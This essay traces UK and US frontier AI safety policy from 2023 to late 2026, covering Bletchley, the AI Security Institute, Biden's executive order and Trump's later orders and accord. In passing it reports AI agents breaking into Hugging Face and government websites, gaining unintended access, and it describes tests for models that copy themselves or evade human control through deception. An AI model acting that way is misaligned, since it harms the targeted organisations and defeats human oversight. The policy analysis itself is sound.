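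In March, existential risk had been an example of something for a future team to monitor. Eight weeks later, the prime minister had discussed it in person and was willing to say so publicly. Because the statement was joint, it is impossible to tell whether Sunak's staff or the companies suggested the phrase.

Most of the statement was more cautious. Sunak defended the white paper's approach as deliberately "agile". The company heads agreed to help the taskforce with its original job, improving public services. Under the statement, the taskforce would also develop approaches to AI safety that would inform other countries. Sunak also described Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion, and two weeks later he announced how he intended to do that.

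### Why Britain wanted a summit

On 7 June, as Sunak arrived in Washington to see President Biden, the government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. At London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation and announced that the three companies would give the government early access to their models.

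Brexit had made such a role more attractive. The EU was negotiating the AI Act without Britain and discussing AI with the United States in a trade and technology council that excluded Britain. Companies follow EU rules to keep access to a very large market, and Britain's was much smaller. But Britain had DeepMind's headquarters, strong universities, capable security services and several years of academic work on extreme risks. Testing frontier models depends more on a few dozen very good people than on a big market, so Britain could plausibly lead the world in it. Sunak, who had studied at Stanford and was far behind in the polls, also had personal and political reasons to want a success in technology.

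Sunak's advisers wanted somewhat different things. Hogarth wanted to slow the AI race and give the state its own experts. Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who chaired Britain's new agency for high-risk research, was much keener on AI's economic promise, but he also thought the state needed to understand the most powerful models. In August Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, to prepare the summit and win over other governments. Henry de Zoete, once an aide to the Conservative minister Michael Gove, advised Sunak on AI from inside Downing Street. A safety summit that also produced a testing body suited all of them, whether they were concerned mainly with extinction or with Britain's standing.

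In September the organisers limited the summit to two kinds of danger from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. They said they did not mean to belittle bias, disinformation or lost jobs, but thought other international bodies and domestic policy could deal with them better. This division of labour was defensible, and it gave Britain a subject no other government had claimed.

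A week before the summit, the government published its own papers on what frontier AI could do and what might go wrong. Sunak gave a speech on the same theme at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people shouldn't lose sleep over it. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made no sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood, and the new institute would work to build that understanding.

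### The Declaration and the institute

Ministers, executives and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and acknowledges that people might fail to keep such systems in line with human intentions. It does not use the word "extinction", and it also covers human rights, fairness and privacy.

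Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the Declaration as a political commitment. It did not require governments to pass a law or stop doing anything, which helps explain why so many could sign. On the scale of uptake, it counts as a mention, though an unusually prominent one.

The AI Safety Institute was the more substantial result. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body under Hogarth that would test advanced models, carry out research and share what it learned. In its later response to the white paper consultation, the government called the institute the world's first government-backed organisation of its kind. The government promised to keep funding at the taskforce's level for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it needed the money.

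The institute had no power to make companies hand over their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had still not let it test their models before release, despite what they had told Sunak. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it still depended on the companies' consent.

### Who was in the room

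On 30 October more than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers published an open letter to Sunak that called the summit "a missed opportunity". They objected that the event was closed and preoccupied with speculative existential risks, and that people already affected by AI at work or in dealings with the state had almost no say. The Trades Union Congress, which helped to organise the letter, had no seat at Bletchley.

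The other complaint was about recruitment. In September, Politico reported on links between the taskforce and effective altruism. Two of the taskforce's first four partner organisations were the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, and ARC Evals, which tested models for signs that they could escape human control. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals' parent body. Paul Christiano, who founded that parent body, sat on the taskforce's advisory board with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Ministers relying on these advisers would hear little doubt that the risk was serious.

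The government's defenders could point out that the board also included the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, two other national security officials and a former head of the Royal College of GPs. Very few people in 2023 had tested a model for dangerous abilities, and many of them had come through the AI safety community, so any competent team would have included people from it. The government also invited critics of the summit's agenda, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, and one of the first day's discussions was about frontier AI's effects on society.

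I find no contradiction between those two accounts of the staff.

The taskforce hired from one community because testers were scarce, but those hires still affected which dangers it looked for first. The unions' complaint is harder to answer because, although there were other forums for discussing bias and jobs, none was hosted by a prime minister.

### Crisis or preparation?

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach to governing AI because policymakers came to see the technology as a crisis and a threat to humanity's public interest. This view took hold after the release of ChatGPT and its rivals, as talk of "existential threats" spread widely. Cheung also treats the ability to set the digital agenda as a form of power in its own right.

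The threat frame fits the timing well. Between March and October, existential risk moved from a passage in a white paper to a prime minister's speech, and the taskforce's focus shifted from public services to dangerous capabilities. No new law or election explains either change. The threat frame also explains why Sunak took charge of a subject that a department could have handled.

The sense of crisis in 2023 explains earlier events less well. Officials had written about non-aligned AGI in 2021, and advisers in Downing Street had been talking to worried researchers for years. The government had announced the taskforce before GPT-4, the pause letter or Geoffrey Hinton's resignation. The sense of crisis also reached Stockholm and many other capitals that set up no similar body in 2023. Britain differed because people in and near government already knew how they wanted to respond.

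Ministers kept their light-touch approach after adding an institute for frontier risks. In February 2024 they confirmed that existing regulators would go on applying the white paper's principles, though they accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI.

Kingdon's three-streams model fits both the crisis and the preparation. In the problem stream, concern grew quickly in the spring. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, reminded the department that a lot had happened since the white paper came out in March, including growing concern about risks to society as a whole. In the policy stream, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed in 2021 that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before its release, which showed that such testing was at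 least possible. In the politics stream, the prime minister was looking for a role for Britain. Hogarth, Clifford and de Zoete connected the three streams.

The theory predicts that proposals and their advocates exist before a policy window opens, and the record could have contradicted this. In Britain, the proposal and several of the advisers were on record before the window opened. No focusing event in Birkland's sense played a part. Famous endorsers also had little effect, since Elon Musk came to Bletchley as a guest and Sunak interviewed him on stage after the main decisions had been made.

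### Labour's missing bill

Labour went into the July 2024 election promising "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had explained that this meant putting the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and requiring the laboratories to release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome. Kyle also said that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, would be catastrophic.

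Labour won, and Kyle became technology secretary. In the King's Speech that month, the government promised to seek appropriate legislation but announced no bill. In January 2025 it adopted a plan for AI and growth, written by Clifford, that included faster construction of data centres and wider use of AI in public services. The next month, newspapers reported that ministers were holding back the safety bill to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration. Ministers then folded it into a "comprehensive" bill, which the consultancy SEC Newgate expected no earlier than mid-2026.

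Kyle's statements make it hard to attribute the delay to disbelief in the risk. Ministers who thought loss of control would be catastrophic still put growth and relations with Washington first. In Lowi's terms, Sunak had only rearranged government and spent some money, whereas Labour had promised to restrict what companies could do.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Opinio Juris treats British policy in this period as a sharp turn with major consequences for AI safety worldwide.

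The shift was less sharp for catastrophic risk. The institute had worked on weapons and hacking from the start, and it continued to study loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People who had hoped the institute would take on discrimination lost more from the name change.

The institute's standing grew after that. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that it was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic gave early access to the Mythos models. According to PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, the institute found that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier development,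 was replying to Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, who had rejected a pause on the grounds that it would leave the technology for other nations to exploit.

### ControlAI goes to Parliament

In December 2024 the campaign group ControlAI began writing to parliamentarians it had never met, offering each a briefing on the risk of extinction and asking them to sign a short statement. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures. These figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-writer. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they disclose that ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

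By their account, about three staff held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Labour members could easily accept the text because it asked the government to deliver "its promise" of binding regulation. Its opening sentence invoked the experts' 22-word extinction statement from 2023, which campaigners still found useful three years later.

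The assessment ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed of recruitment. The comparison is generous to ControlAI in places. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI had after sixteen months, though it had a sympathetic press and majority public support. The assessment treats signing an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition, as little more than adding a name to a list, but it treats signing ControlAI's statement as a demanding request. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign relied on such a motion and ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

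The signatories to ControlAI's campaign have not yet secured a law. The Lords held two debates after the campaign, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large-scale loss of life. The House had not considered it when the assessment appeared.

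Companies, meanwhile, were meeting ministers. In official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and the co-writer counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Meetings don't prove influence, and ControlAI had chosen to focus on backbenchers, but these figures may help explain why winning over 125 legislators might not change a minister's plans.

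In July 2026, Kamal Ahmed interviewed Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). Berger wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat and to invest heavily in British AI. The second aim is close to the taskforce's original purpose.

### Where policy stands in late 2026

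Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and reports followed in the autumn of agents attacking government websites in several countries. As pressure for a law grew, Narayan's answers varied. In a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

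A few days later, at Labour's conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, since copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he therefore refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The lawyer John Buyers thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not name a bill.

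The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in the government's powers. The MPs praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Nobody in government could require a company to hand over a model before release, report an incident or halt a deployment. The committee recommended legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

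Burnham raised the subject to the top of the government's agenda on 30 November, the day after the institute's directors wrote to him. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak in 2023, and Burnikell said they believed, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

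Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs and called for humans to stay in control of AI. According to a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), the prime minister credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". He said that the institute, other leaders and the AI companies had prompted his intervention, and that some of the companies had told him intervention was needed. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman; all three had met Sunak in May 2023.

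The letter is good evidence that the uptake of 2023 lasted. Interest in Downing Street fell after Sunak left, but the institute kept its staff and its access to models, and three years later its directors were able to warn a prime minister of another party. Haas expected experts to have lasting influence once they held posts inside government, and the letter is a clear example. A cyberattack also contributed to the letter's effect. It had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said attackers had used AI tools.

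The new commitments are mostly about money, coordination and diplomacy. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and another £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defence and protecting public services. Burnham also wants the G20, which Britain leads in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

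*The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) noted on 1 December that Labour was still refusing to commit to new AI laws. The cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend was still before Parliament, and the change ministers announced was a review of whether its rules should cover government services.

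## The White House: voluntary commitments and the 2023 executive order

In the first week of October 2022, the Biden administration issued two very different AI policies. On October 4, the White House science office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. On October 7, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A year later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which drew on both and added duties for companies whose models might help someone build a weapon or evade human control.

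The National Law Review described the Blueprint as a non-binding set of five principles. Under them, people should have safe and effective systems, protection against discrimination, privacy, an explanation of automated decisions and a human they could turn to instead. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022) reported that the Blueprint's examples of harm were patient-care systems that had proved unsafe or biased, and hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities. The science office asked for testing before deployment, mainly to find out whether a system would work safely and fairly in places like hospitals and banks.

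The chip controls came from a small group of White House officials who had wanted them since 2021. One of them, Ben Buchanan, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he was convinced by 2020 research on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably when trained with more computation. He therefore expected computing power to decide who led in AI. He credits Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, with hearing the group out while most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The group didn't have to persuade anyone that AGI was coming, because they could point to the chips' existing uses in nuclear weapons and code-breaking.

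### From a meeting to written promises

In March 2023 Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, demonstrated ChatGPT to him in the Oval Office (Levy, 2024, *Meet the Woman Who Showed President Biden ChatGPT*). On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Other participants included Sullivan, Prabhakar, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, and the president's advisers on domestic and economic policy (White House, 2023).

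Vice President Harris, senior officials and tech CEOs discussed how to make AI systems transparent, test their safety and protect them from attackers, according to Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). Officials also told the companies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The agenda was more cautious than that of the Downing Street meeting three weeks later, when Rishi Sunak and three of the same companies publicly named existential threats.

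By 21 July the White House had persuaded seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to make written commitments on safety, security and trust. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests would cover "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Under the full text, the companies would also check for bias and discrimination and test whether a model could copy itself. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for that ability before its release, so the idea probably came from testers in the AI safety community.

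The promises on testing applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and nobody could enforce them. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a valuable first step but thought they had to lead to binding regulation. Eight more companies joined in September, when White House staff were already drafting the executive order.

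### Who wrote the order

Most of what the public knows about Biden's motives comes from two aides. In *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) report that Zients recalled the president wanting staff to move as fast as the technology or faster. Biden thought government had acted too late on social media and that young people's mental health had suffered for it. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, remembered Biden looking at fake images of himself and his dog, reading bad AI poetry, and hearing that three seconds of someone's voice were enough to fake a whole conversation.

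Reed also watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, and Reed said that if the president hadn't already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about". This often-repeated story explains little, because the film reached cinemas only nine days before the companies signed their commitments. Officials had been negotiating those commitments for weeks, and they already covered biological weapons, hacking and self-copying. The demonstrations mattered more, though for a different part of the order. Boak and O'Brien connect them with Biden's interest in labelling AI-generated content and protecting older people from fraud.

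Buchanan became special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to an interview on Audioboom, and led the work on the provisions on dangerous models from the chief of staff's office, according to his hosts at CSIS (2024). The economic adviser Elizabeth Kelly also worked on the order. Buchanan had entered government through Jason Matheny, his former director at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) says that Matheny recruited him under a law that lets universities lend staff to government. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

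Matheny had left the White House for RAND in 2022, but RAND also contributed to the order. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny demanding an explanation. Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which covers dangerous models. He added that the order contained all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. RAND described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions and told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

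Cruz opposed the order, and he spends much of his letter trying to connect it with censorship of social media, a link for which he offers little evidence. The overlap with Alstott's testimony is stronger evidence of RAND's role, though it can't show which came first, since the White House and RAND may already have been exchanging drafts by mid-September. RAND did not get everything it had wanted. In April, Alstott had circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, but the order contained no licences. It seems that RAND staff helped to write section 4 and that White House officials, who already thought in terms of computing power, decided how far it would go.

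Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with harms that were already happening, and the order has sections on workers, discrimination and privacy. Barack Obama, whose administration had set aside concerns about superintelligence in 2016, met AI executives and congressional leaders. An aide told Good Morning America that Obama raised both national security and bias with the companies. On 26 October Biden reviewed the draft with his staff in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, and he signed the order four days later.

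### What companies had to report

Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) prints the order over 36 pages. Its main term is the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could with small changes perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Biden gave three examples:

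- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets automatically
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation"

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users reaching the dangerous abilities.

Biden had no new statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president collect information from industry. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. A company developing a model covered by the order, or planning to, had to describe its training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report its red-team results. Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance on testing,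 those results had to include any tests the company had run of whether the model could help with biological weapons, attack software or replicate itself. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

BABL AI's *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order* summarises the administration's January 2024 progress report, which confirmed that the Commerce Department had used its power to compel developers to report test results. This was a binding rule, the highest of the four degrees of uptake, but it was mild. A company whose model did badly in a test had to tell the government but could still release the model.

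### A threshold above the models of 2023

Nobody can tell in advance whether a model will be good at designing viruses, so the order relied on the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

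Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, from July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Meta could have used about 119 times as much computation before it had to report. The table below shows the same calculation for other models. OpenAI and Google kept their figures secret, so the last two rows are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

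| Model | Released | Operations in training | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | Under 1% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 4% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 20% |
| Gemini Ultra | Announced December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | About 50% |

The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, so the same work would take about a month. The cluster would have needed between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips of the time, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

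So the general threshold covered none of the language models on the market when Biden signed the order. It was meant for the next generation, and companies had to report models they were still planning, so officials could learn of a model before it existed. The high threshold also spared universities and start-ups, and gave large companies little immediate reason to object. By outside estimates, one of the first released models to reach it was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump had revoked the order.

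### The institute at NIST

Biden had told NIST to write guidelines for testing. On 1 November 2023, while ministers were meeting at Bletchley, Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up a US AI Safety Institute at NIST. Kelly became its director in February 2024, and Paul Christiano, who had advised Britain's taskforce, became its head of AI safety that April. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. Like its British counterpart, it depended on the companies' consent for this access.

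In the same London speech, Harris resisted the narrow definition of AI safety used by Sunak's organisers. She asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan. The administration never chose between focusing on catastrophic risks and focusing on present harms, and the order covered both.

### Why weapons travelled further than superintelligence

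The 2023 order does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, although hundreds of experts had warned of extinction five months earlier. The drafters had practical reasons to write about weapons and hacking instead. The government already had departments for both, but none for superintelligence. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, could build tests for nuclear and biological dangers, and Biden told it to consider nothing beyond "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do.

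Officials could also agree on such measures without agreeing about the future of AI, as they had with the chip controls. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy may still want to know whether a chatbot can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Sceptics can ask for test results from an existing chatbot, but not from a machine that hasn't been built. Few politicians of either party want to be seen opposing a defence against bioterrorism, either.

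The 2023 executive order listed loss of control third, after weapons and cyberattack, and described it as a behaviour that testers could look for in a model. This made the concern acceptable but also easy to drop, since a later president could keep the tests for weapons and hacking and leave out the one for loss of control.

### What Trump kept in 2025

Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). The reporting duty lapsed, and the Commerce Department had not finished the permanent version it proposed in September 2024.

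In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But most of the work he gave the centre concerned national security, including testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessing foreign systems.

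The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 is mostly about building data centres, removing rules and beating China. It also warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks involving cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and makes CAISI responsible for evaluating systems for these risks with the companies that develop them. Much of Biden's safety policy is recognisable in what the Trump administration did that year.

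| Biden's policy | Under Trump in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the largest models | Ended |
| Government tests for help with weapons and hacking | Kept, as evaluation of national security risks |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Kept, with a promise of stronger enforcement |
| NIST's voluntary risk framework | Kept, but without its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
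| Attention to models that evade human control | Reduced to funding research on interpretability and control |
| Measures on equity and civil rights | Dropped |

The parts of the executive order about security lasted, but those closest to the Blueprint did not. The change of government did more damage to the agenda on present harms than talk of catastrophe had, though critics in 2023 had feared that such talk would crowd those harms out.

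### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. Scientific American (2026) reported that Mythos partly inspired a new executive order on AI safety. A draft of the order would have set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to their strongest models 90 days before release.

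Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had already left his post as the president's AI adviser, telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement. One source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", and Trump told reporters he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

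Trump's side was divided. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly wanted the order signed, and a few days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory tests. Senior aides then persuaded the president that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed on 2 June without a ceremony. The main change was from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* because companies could now take part without delaying a launch.

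The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) replaces the compute threshold with a secret test. The National Security Agency measures how well a model can attack computer systems and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. Trump also specified that the relevant section does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

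This resembles the requirement Trump had revoked, but less closely than PPC Land (2026) suggested. Biden compelled companies to send reports but gave officials no right to examine a model. Participation is voluntary under Trump, but companies that take part hand over the model itself, so the government learns far more than it would from a report. Measuring an ability directly is also better than guessing at it from the size of a training run, although outsiders can't check a classified benchmark.

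The 2026 test is much narrower in scope, covering only cyberattack and not mentioning biological weapons or models that escape control. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objected that the order strengthens computer systems against attack but requires nothing concrete to make AI itself secure. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the draft, accepted that early access could slow companies down, strain CAISI's staff and let officials favour some firms over others. They still thought a settled voluntary process was better than private case-by-case arrangements or rules made in a panic after an attack.

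### The accord of September 2026

An attack came within weeks, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with six technology leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each board to read the auditors' findings. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that they also promised protections against AI systems gaining access they weren't meant to have, as OpenAI's agents had in July.

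The accord closely resembles Biden's commitments of July 2023, and several of the same companies signed both. The auditor is new, since in 2023 the companies agreed to outside testing of their models but not to outside checks on their management. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. As Rugaber and colleagues note, the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to.

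The hacking incidents were critics' best argument against self-policing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned that the consequences would grow as models improved, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The signatories had themselves written that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But on the same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology.

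Trump had also told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term that Biden's drafters had avoided now applied to a government chatbot for questions about public services. It was Amodei, standing with the president, who said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

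## The US Congress: attention without a frontier AI law

Between May 2023 and early December 2026, members of Congress held many hearings on AI and proposed licences, safety tests and emergency shutdowns. None of these proposals became law. Congress could legislate on AI when the victims were easy to identify. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, passed the House 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

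### Altman asks for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology by playing an AI-generated imitation of his voice. The voice software had been trained on his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

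Senator Richard Blumenthal's witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising the AI industry. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and supposed that Altman had been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Marcus then told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman conceded that the industry could do significant harm to the world.

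John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that some part of the AI community might kill everyone, intentionally or not, and to say in plain English what rules they would write. Altman suggested a new agency that would license any model above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Marcus favoured a review before release, like the one for new medicines. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

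Jeff Alstott of RAND had already circulated his licensing plan on Capitol Hill in April, but now a company head had publicly asked for licensing. The subcommittee continued its hearings, and in July it heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks.

On 8 September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page framework. It would have required companies building models like GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent oversight body, and allowed people harmed by AI to sue. The framework went further than Biden's executive order the next month, which required reports but no licences. The senators never turned the whole framework into a bill.

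### Nine private forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought hearings at which each senator gets five minutes would never produce good AI policy. Between September and December 2023, he instead held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, organised with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 60 senators attended the first, and the guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands.

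Later forums dealt with innovation, jobs, high-risk uses, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio attended, as did Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that warns about the dangers of superintelligence. So did sceptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

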